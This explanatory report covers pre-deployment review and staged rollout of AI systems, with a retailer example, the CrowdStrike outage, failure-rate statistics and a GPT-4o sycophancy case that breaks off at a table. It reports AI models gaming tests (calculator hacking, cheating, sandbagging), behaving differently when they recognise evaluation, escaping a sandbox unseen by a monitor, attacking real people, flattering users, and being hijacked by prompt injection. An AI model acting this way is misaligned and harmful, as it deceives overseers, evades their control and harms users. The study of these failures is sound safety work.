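# Pre-deployment review and staged rollout of AI systems: how they limit harm, and how they fail

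## How review gates and staged rollouts work

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often change them, for example by replacing the model inside a product, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to a new tool. Any of these changes can make the system worse in unexpected ways. Two practices limit the damage. In pre-deployment review, the developer tests the changed system and has people judge the results before release. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to growing shares of users, places or tasks, and decides before each increase whether to go ahead. Software companies used both practices long before chatbots existed, and most of the terms come from them.

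A review gate is a point that a system may not pass until named people have approved specified evidence. If no particular person has to approve, or the required evidence isn't written down, the review doesn't work as a gate. A staged rollout is based on the assumption that some faults will get past the gate. It is meant to limit the blast radius, which is how much harm a failure can do before someone stops it, measured by the number of people, systems or actions affected.

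An imaginary furniture retailer has an AI assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200. About 40,000 customers write to it every day. The retailer's engineers have just finished a new model for the assistant and want to switch to it.

### Testing before release

Offline tests come first because they are cheap and can't hurt anyone. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes them as tests that do not touch the live system, such as running a model on validation data in a separate environment. The retailer's engineers replay a few thousand old conversations whose right answers they know, then compare the new model's score on each kind of request with the current model's. The lead engineer decides whether the update goes ahead, using limits the team set beforehand. Suppose the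 new model handles delivery questions better but wrongly refuses 6% of valid refunds, up from 2%. If the limit was 3%, the lead engineer sends the update back. Without a set limit, someone would probably have argued that the better delivery answers made up for the extra wrong refusals.

Next, people who know the work talk to the model freely. The retailer uses two refund clerks and a consumer lawyer, who write up their judgements and attach transcripts. One clerk notices that the assistant keeps mentioning a 60-day returns policy that does not exist, so confidently that no customer would check. The head of customer service decides at this step, and a promise the company might have to honour is reason enough to stop the release. However, an expert's unease is easier to overrule than a failed test because it can't be measured against a threshold.

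The next step is attack testing, or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. If an assistant can use tools, someone other than the person typing can attack it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read later, such as a web page or a document. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. At the furniture shop, a tester types a command into the "delivery notes" box of an order and waits for the assistant to look that order up. The evidence is a list of the attacks that worked, what each one obtained and how many tries it took. The head of security decides whether the update goes ahead, and a single attack that reveals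 another customer's address stops it.

A capable model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its behaviour in all of these tests can then be a poor guide to what it will do with customers. A few thousand trials can also easily miss rare faults.

### Approval, and what the approvers look for

The update now reaches the gate. The heads of customer service and security, plus an executive whose bonus does not depend on the launch date, review the test results and decide whether to approve it. Developers of large general-purpose models also publish this kind of evidence in a system card, which reports a model's tests and safety findings.

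Approvers need to check both how the model behaved and whether there are control gaps, which are missing or ineffective safeguards around the model. A model can pass every test while these gaps remain.

- **The alarm has no owner.** The monitoring system raises an alarm if refunds double within an hour. An approver asks who receives it at three on a Sunday morning, and it turns out to go to the mailbox of a team that no longer exists. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the FBI and Australia's cyber agency, tells manufacturers to write down acceptable error rates, what staff should do when errors exceed them, and who escalates to whom.
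- **Nobody has tried the rollback.** The plan says "return to the previous version". When the engineers try it, the old version cannot read conversations that the new one has saved. The CISA guide recommends checks that a rollback has actually worked, and regular practice with simulated incidents.
- **The assistant has too much access.** Its account in the payment system can issue refunds of any size. The $200 limit exists only as a sentence in its instructions. Qi and colleagues list least-privilege permissions, meaning only the access that the task needs, among the basic parts of a trustworthy agent. The fix is to put the limit into the payment system, where no clever message can talk the assistant out of it.
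- **One serious harm has no test.** Nobody checked what the assistant does when a customer writes that a bookcase has fallen on a child. A "pre-mortem", which CISA also recommends, is one way to find such holes: the team lists ways the release could go wrong, drawing on past failures, and then looks for the test that covers each.

None of these four findings came from the model's scores. Two of them, the alarm with no owner and the excessive access, would remain problems even if the retailer kept the old model. The approvers send the plan back for four repairs and approve it two weeks later.

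### From shadow mode to full release

The new model first handles real customers' questions in shadow mode, where it runs on real inputs but its outputs don't take effect. AWS describes a setup in which both models receive the same traffic and only the older one answers. The retailer gets thousands of paired answers to today's questions instead of last year's, and the lead engineer decides whether the differences are acceptable. The update would stop here if clerks disagreed with many more of the refund decisions, or if replies were slow. The engineers have to connect the shadow model to a dummy payment system, or it will pay people twice. Shadow mode is also a poor test of long conversations, because each customer is replying to the old model's answers.

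At some point, real people have to use the new version of an AI system. A canary is the small first share of live traffic that receives a new version while engineers compare it with the old one. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how its engineers release software, gives an example. If a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, releasing it to everyone makes 20% of all requests fail, while releasing it to 5% of traffic makes 1% fail.

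In the same example, a 1% error rate hardly shows on a graph of the whole service, so the engineers must plot each version separately. The old and new versions should also run side by side. Google's engineers warn against switching everybody over and comparing this week with last week, because something else may have changed in between, such as a sale or a strike at the delivery firm.

Choosing what to measure is harder for an assistant than for a web server. Google's engineers suggest a dozen measures at most, starting with failed requests and slow ones. Those would show whether the retailer's assistant replied, but not whether the reply was true. The retailer therefore also tracks money refunded per conversation, complaints, and requests for a human, and has clerks read a random sample of conversations each day. It sets a soak period of a week, a fixed time that the change must run at limited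 exposure before anyone widens it. A week covers a weekend and Monday's rush of returns, but would miss a dispute that surfaces when the credit-card bill arrives.

Rollback decisions can be split between software and people. *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, Australian government guidance for its agencies, calls for automatic rollback when a failure meets a preset definition of "critical", with humans deciding about everything else. At the retailer, software reverts the update if refunds per conversation triple, and the release manager decides what to do about less severe problems.

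If the week goes well, the share rises to 5%, then 25%, then 100%, with the same evidence checked again at each step. Real companies vary the order. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, which covers an AI feature that helps programmers write code, starts with the team that builds the feature, then adds all company staff, then customers, preferably by percentage. Testing on staff first suits GitLab because its staff write code. A furniture shop's employees already know the returns policy, so they would be poor substitutes for confused customers.

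Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimated that a canary stage prevents a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. This is one company's estimate for conventional software, and it still leaves three quarters of incidents to other safeguards.

Rollback means returning live traffic to an earlier version. AWS lists two alternatives. A fallback replaces the model with a simple, reliable rule, such as replying "a clerk will email you", and a roll-through moves on to the next version. Whichever the retailer picks, the main measure is response lag, the time from the first detected failure until the system stops causing harm. An automatic trigger can cut that lag to minutes, but a rollback can't undo a disclosure the assistant has already made, such as giving an address to a stranger.

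### Other ways to limit exposure

Limiting the percentage of users is only one way to keep a release small, and it is the wrong way for some risks. One per cent of the retailer's traffic is 400 conversations a day. If the assistant can issue refunds of any size, a single conversation could cause a very large loss.

Releasing a system to a random share of users allows a fair comparison, because the people in it resemble everybody else. A trusted group doesn't offer that, but its members will report problems and are unlikely to abuse the system. The most common form is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use a model before any public release. Internal deployment can look safer than it is, because staff often connect the model to company systems that no customer could reach. A developer can put a gate before this step too, as Anthropic did with its model Claude Mythos Preview.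 In a limited release, only a chosen group of outside users gets access. Releasing by place, such as one city or one country, suits systems whose risks depend on local conditions, and lets the developer keep people nearby to deal with problems.

The remaining limits restrict what the system may do, however many people use it. The retailer could use the new model only for delivery questions and leave refunds to the old one. It could limit the assistant's permissions so that it can read orders but not change them. Or it could reduce human review over time, with a clerk approving every refund in the first month, only those above $50 in the second, and a sample after that.

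Governments have begun to recommend such limits for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore published a framework for agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to FutureCIO, the framework tells organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints that require human approval. It also recommends gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, according to Conventus Law.

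Every limit described so far depends on the developer running the system. The retailer can roll back because each customer's message passes through its own servers, where its engineers choose which model answers. A developer gives up that choice by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but existing copies still work, and their owners can alter them, remove safeguards or pass them on. A developer can still offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. Publishing them is irreversible, though, so the review before that step has to be good enough that the developer can do without a rollback.

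### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

The best-documented example of what happens without a staged rollout comes from conventional software. CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. Its program, the Falcon sensor, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error crashes the whole computer. The company updates the sensor with either new code or what it calls Rapid Response Content, a file of settings describing suspicious behaviour to watch for.

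CrowdStrike already released its sensor code in stages, but not its settings. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new sensor went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a congressional hearing that the company had not treated settings as code because they were "strictly configuration information" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). It sent out 10 to 12 settings updates a day, each to all customers in one session, to keep up with attackers.

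In its review, CrowdStrike gave three grounds for releasing the update of 19 July: a stress test in March, trust in the validator (the program that checks each settings file), and the success of earlier releases of the same type. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows why these were weak grounds. In February the company had added a feature for spotting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs pass messages. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the 21st field held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the tests and in all four earlier releases, so the sensor never had to read the missing input.

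On 19 July one new setting required a specific value in field 21. The validator checked the file against a definition that specified 21 fields, and passed it. Sensors then tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which made them read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. The four earlier successes gave false reassurance because none of them had tested the part that failed.

The file went live at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the world's total. Because important services relied on these devices, airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4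 billion in losses.

Withdrawing the file took a little over an hour and protected computers that had not yet received it. Technicians at first had to repair the computers that had already crashed by hand, and the recovery took ten days. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) dates the first automated repairs to 22 July and the return of about 99% of sensors to 29 July.

A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, since affected machines crashed the next time Windows passed the sensor a message of the relevant kind. By Google's proportional arithmetic, a 1% canary would have exposed roughly 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Releasing the update inside CrowdStrike first might have exposed no customers, and Meyers told the committee that the new process would catch such a fault before it left the company. However, this fault was easy to detect because it crashed machines.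 An AI assistant that invents a returns policy is harder to catch because nothing crashes.

CrowdStrike made many of the repairs quickly. Its *Executive Summary* (2024), dated 6 August, lists a new system of deployment rings as complete. Settings now go to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to general release, with "bake-in time" (a soak period) after each expansion. Customers can delay or refuse updates, though Meyers pointed out that they then run without the latest threat information. The company also corrected the count of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every field with specific values. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a sensor that detects repeated crashes and puts the machine into safe mode without human help. This addresses the slow part of the recovery, which staging alone would not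 have fixed.

The CISA guide followed in October 2024, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) mentioned the outage when introducing it. In the guide, the agencies say that all configuration changes, as well as code, should pass through defined phases. In late 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, was still sending some configuration changes to its entire network at once, and it had global outages on 18 November and 5 December. The first began with a bad data file for a machine-learning classifier that detects bots. By May 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most of its internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. For at least one major system, it now gives new releases to non-paying customers first.

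## What tests and small rollouts can detect

CrowdStrike could have found its fault with a handful of test computers, because the update reliably crashed machines. AI systems usually go wrong much less often, perhaps once in a thousand conversations or once in a million. Simple probability gives the number of trials needed to see such a failure, and the amount of harm a small rollout can prevent when the trials miss it.

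### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails in a certain way with probability p each time someone uses it. Suppose also that the uses are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The system gets through a single use without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n uses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that testers see at least one failure in n uses is therefore:

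1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that happens once in 1,000 uses has only a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials, and a 95% chance in 3,000. The furniture retailer, which replays a few thousand old conversations, would probably catch such a failure. A one-in-a-million failure has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 trials, but it would happen about 100 times a day on a service with 100 million daily uses.

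More often, testers have seen no failures in n trials and want to know how high the failure rate p could still be. They usually solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the value of p at which a run with no failures would happen only 5% of the time. For small p the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A single failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

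These bounds matter for a small pilot in Utah. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the physician found no errors among the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor reviewed it. Finding no errors among all 500 would lower the bound to 0.6%.

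The true rate may be far below either bound. The bounds cover only errors that the physician recognises, so they leave out a bad reaction that the patient never reports. This evidence is probably good enough for acne, partly because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but 500 patients would be weak evidence that an AI could prescribe insulin safely. The weekly sample adds little protection against rare errors. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 0.5% of all prescriptions were wrong, the physician would have about a 10% chance of seeing an error in a given week.

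### How many failures happen before a stop

When a failure gets past the tests, the harm depends on how soon somebody notices it and how quickly the developer responds. Let V be the number of uses a day at full release, s the share that go to the new version, d the chance that anyone notices a given failure, and L the response lag in days.

Failures pass unnoticed until somebody spots one. If each has a chance d of being noticed, the first alarm takes 1/d failures on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. The system then keeps running for L days while the developer finds out what is wrong and shuts it down. It handles V·s uses a day in that time and fails in a fraction p of them. The expected number of failures before the system stops is therefore:

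1/d + p·V·s·L

Suppose a new version of a service fails once in a million uses, the service has 100 million uses a day, people notice one failure in ten, and the developer needs a day to respond. The developer should expect 10 failures by the time someone notices one, whatever share of traffic the new version gets. During the response, it should expect 1 more failure if the new version gets 1% of traffic and 100 more if it gets all of it, for totals of 11 and 110.

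A canary therefore reduces harm only during the response lag. The ten failures before the alarm happen either way, over ten days with the canary or two and a half hours without it. The table shows results for the same fault when the other numbers change.

| Share exposed | Chance of noticing a failure | Response lag | Expected failures | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 day | 11 | 10 days |
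| 100% | 10% | 1 day | 110 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 50% | 1 hour | 2 | 2 days |
| 100% | 50% | 1 hour | 6 | 29 minutes |

A developer that notices half of all failures and can shut the system down within an hour does better without a canary (6 failures) than a slow, inattentive developer does with one (11). Monitoring and a practised rollback deserve at least as much effort as choosing the rollout percentages. A canary helps most in cases like the CrowdStrike failure, where customers noticed immediately and so nearly all the harm came during the response lag.

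In the 1% canary with poor monitoring, an alarm comes once every ten days on average, so a one-week soak has a 50% chance of ending without one. The developer would then widen the release and lose most of the canary's benefit. A 95% chance of an alarm would require a 30-day soak. Short checks can miss problems however careful the reviewers are, and Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview did miss behaviours that were discovered later.

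### When failures are not independent

The formulas assume that each use is independent and equally likely to fail. Real use violates these assumptions in several ways, most of which make a canary release with no observed failures weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Some harms take time to appear. Suppose each failure in the example becomes visible only 30 days later, when a credit-card bill arrives. The system then runs for 31 days, instead of one, after the failure that eventually raises the alarm. The expected number of failures rises to 41 with 1% exposed and to 3,110 with everyone exposed. The canary now prevents far more failures than before, but only if the developer keeps it small for longer than a month.

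The canary's users may also be early adopters who use the assistant in ways that never trigger the fault, so that p is close to zero for them and much higher for the general public. Choosing users at random mostly fixes this, but conversations from the same customer still resemble each other and so provide less information than independent ones. If 200 customers hold 50 conversations each, and the correlation between one customer's conversations is 0.1, the 10,000 conversations provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.18% instead of 0.03%.

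Attackers can time their attacks. Someone who has found a way to make the retailer's assistant pay false refunds has good reason to wait until every customer has the new version, since an early attempt could lead to a rollback. Random selection does not help, because p rises after the full release.

Some faults affect every exposed user at once, such as those triggered by a particular date or by another company's service going down. This leaves no time to stop the system after the first few failures. A canary limits such harm only if the trigger occurs during the canary period.

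### Small changes in common behaviour

Many changes for the worse are small increases in failures that aren't rare. Suppose the retailer's old model wrongly refuses 1% of refund requests and the new one 1.2%. Any test of a few thousand requests would reveal wrongful refusals by both models, but the difference between their rates is hard to see. Out of 4,000 requests each, the old model would wrongly refuse about 40 and the new one about 48, and chance alone often produces a gap of nine or ten between two such counts.

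The number of observations that each group needs is approximately:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (called 80% power). Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 observations per group, while detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

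A 1% canary gives the retailer 400 observations a day on the new model. The very large comparison group reduces the number needed from the canary to about 23,000, but collecting them would still take nearly two months, even if every conversation concerned a refund. With half the traffic on each model, the test would take just over two days.

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes a release procedure built around this trade-off at the professional network LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 live experiments a year. The statistical noise in a comparison is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of users on the new version, so it is smallest when q is 50%. LinkedIn's staff had been ignoring this, waiting about 6 days at 5% and about 6.5 days at 50%. In 2015, they used more than 300 different sequences of rollout percentages.

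Xu and colleagues divided a release into four phases:

- **Small shares, to limit risk.** The team increases the share as soon as it judges the risk to be small, and doesn't wait for statistically significant results.
- **Half the users, to measure.** This lasts at least a week, since a single day's results give too much weight to the heaviest users.
- **Larger shares, if the servers need testing.** Each step takes a day or less.
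- **A holdout, if there is something to learn.** The team keeps perhaps 5% of users on the old version for more than a month, to see whether the effect lasts.

Keeping a rollout small for a long time can do more harm than expanding it. In one example, a new feature loses 1% of revenue. Two days at 50% of traffic is enough to detect the loss, but two weeks at 10% is not. The two-week rollout also loses more money, because it exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days of total traffic, compared with one day for the shorter rollout.

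That reasoning works for small average losses. But if an assistant might disclose a customer's address, a single failure matters, and testing it on half the traffic would be reckless. A developer has to decide which kind of problem it is looking for before it chooses a percentage. It also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, failed to do this in 2025, when a GPT-4o update that flattered users did well in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions).

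### Widening under a risk budget

Teams often choose rollout percentages such as 1%, 5% and 25% out of habit. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, proposed calculating them instead. The developer first sets a budget, which is the most harm it will accept over the whole rollout, and a tolerance, which is the acceptable chance of exceeding that budget. An algorithm then picks the largest group for each stage that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within the tolerance.

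Harm here means the difference between what happened to users of the new version and what would have happened to the same users on the old one. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so the algorithm estimates it from the users who stayed on the old version and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Early on, there is little data, so the uncertainty is large and only a small group is safe. As evidence accumulates that the new version is harmless, the permitted group grows, up to half of all users. If no group size is safe enough, the algorithm sets the size of the next group to zero.

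The retailer might allow $10,000 in extra refunds over ten stages, with a 5% chance of overspending, or about 0.5% per stage if spread evenly. After 400 conversations, the new model seems to cost an extra $0.50 per conversation, give or take $1. To keep the chance of overspending at 0.5%, the retailer has to plan for a true extra cost of about $3 per conversation. The budget would then cover roughly 3,300 conversations, including the 400 already completed, so the next stage can take somewhat fewer than 3,000.

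In simulations with ten stages of 500 users and a tolerance of 5%, the rollouts exceeded their budget about 1.2% of the time. This held for four patterns of data, including some that violated the algorithm's assumption that outcomes follow a bell curve. Li and colleagues also applied the method to summary figures from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. When they held back part of the budget for later stages, the algorithm's schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement.

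The method failed in a simulation where the new version got worse at every stage. The algorithm sets each group's size from past results, so it kept admitting more users than the budget allowed. Refund fraud could easily follow that pattern as customers tell each other about a weakness. A budget also works only for harm that shows up quickly and can be added up in a single unit, which is true of lost money but not of a disclosed address. An average over a few thousand users is almost useless for estimating the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster.

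### Forecasting failures before release

All the methods above rely on data from past trials. Researchers have also tried to predict, before release, failures that a test is too small to show.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. An ordinary test uses each question once and would usually record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measured each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the dangerous answer. This makes it possible to rank questions by risk even when the model passes an ordinary test on all of them.

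To make the forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, predicts that for the most dangerous questions, this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the question's rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest-ranked questions in the test and extend it to rarer ones. From 1,000 questions, for example, they can measure how the score rises from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000, and use that to estimate the score of the worst in 100,000.

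To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They made forecasts from small samples of the questions and compared them with results from the rest. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% came that close and 34% were too low, an error that gives the developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

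Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is likely to get a harmful answer. If 100,000 people each ask a question with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer.

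An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is precise enough to distinguish a failure expected every hour from one expected every few months, but not to decide a close call at a review gate. Jones and colleagues also drew the test questions and the "deployment" questions from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who turn to new kinds of task, though a release exposes the model to both.

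In June 2026, OpenAI announced a method that tests a new model on real conversations instead of invented ones, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other models then counted the known kinds. After the release, the researchers repeated the counts on live traffic and compared them with the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

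The best-known result is that Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). All 13 were categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had provoked bad answers before, got 7 of the 13 right. Across all the categories the researchers tracked, including those the usual test doesn't cover, the simulation was correct for 84% of such large changes. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't tell which forecasts the 92% applies to.

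The main comparison that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance went less well. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, largely because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those.

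Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have let that model through. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the live one, such as how the tools responded. With a perfect copy of the live set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The audit would still have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, and none of OpenAI's tests at the time checked for it.

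Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live services would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another model invent the tools' responses, and gave it a copy of the original code and records of past responses. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, the simulated transcript was chosen 11.6% of the time.

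Outsiders can run the same procedure on public data, but its estimates are less accurate. The researchers tried it on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. Its estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

Deployment Simulation tests ordinary use well but is likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Like shadow mode, Deployment Simulation is also a poor test of long conversations.

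### Models that recognise tests

The calculations in this section work only if p is the same in testing as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make p lower in tests. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real uses but recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well in those, 3,000 tests have an 11% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 95% if it couldn't recognise any. Running more of the same tests would raise that chance only slowly, and if the model recognised every test, no number of them would expose the fault.

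Standard tests are easy for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified as tests 5.1% of simulated deployments and 5.4% of real conversations, many of which involved schoolwork or users trying out the model. These results are a strong argument for testing with real conversations, despite the errors in the forecasts.

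A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The same researchers therefore looked for reasoning about graders or oversight in the notes GPT-5.2 writes before answering. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% of one group of tests for deceptive behaviour and 76% of a group of tests for cheating on tasks.

There is less evidence on whether such thoughts change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model was given a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. It made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Although peralice calls the work very tentative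 and it covers a single task, the design is the right one because it changes only the cue and measures what the model then does.

Developers rarely publish that comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43% of audit transcripts they linked the model's suspicion of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the system card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The risk report also raises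 the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published findings on 2 December 2026. In one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. A clean result from the test of Claude Mythos 5.2 is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may behave differently. The 96% figure doesn't show that the model did so, or that the test results were wrong.

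Developers could respond by relying less on tests and more on monitoring in live use, where they often have one model watch another. More monitoring raises d, the chance of noticing a failure. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reasons to expect d to fall, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some properties monitors depend on were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

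One of those properties is that models write down their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. AISI's researchers also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

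Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence against a model even when its reasoning shows that it believed nothing was real.

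## GPT-4o in 2025: an update launched over testers' doubts

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on Friday 25 April, and by that weekend users were posting screenshots of the chatbot praising almost anything they typed. This is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

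Some of the screenshots were funny, such as one in which ChatGPT told a user who asked about opening a café for soggy cereal that the idea had potential. Others were alarming. Fortune described the model encouraging someone who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions ChatGPT praising people who said they had stopped taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

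### What the review checked

OpenAI described its review process a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account of the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Employees called the eventual winner HH.

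| Review step | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Evidence | Generally good |
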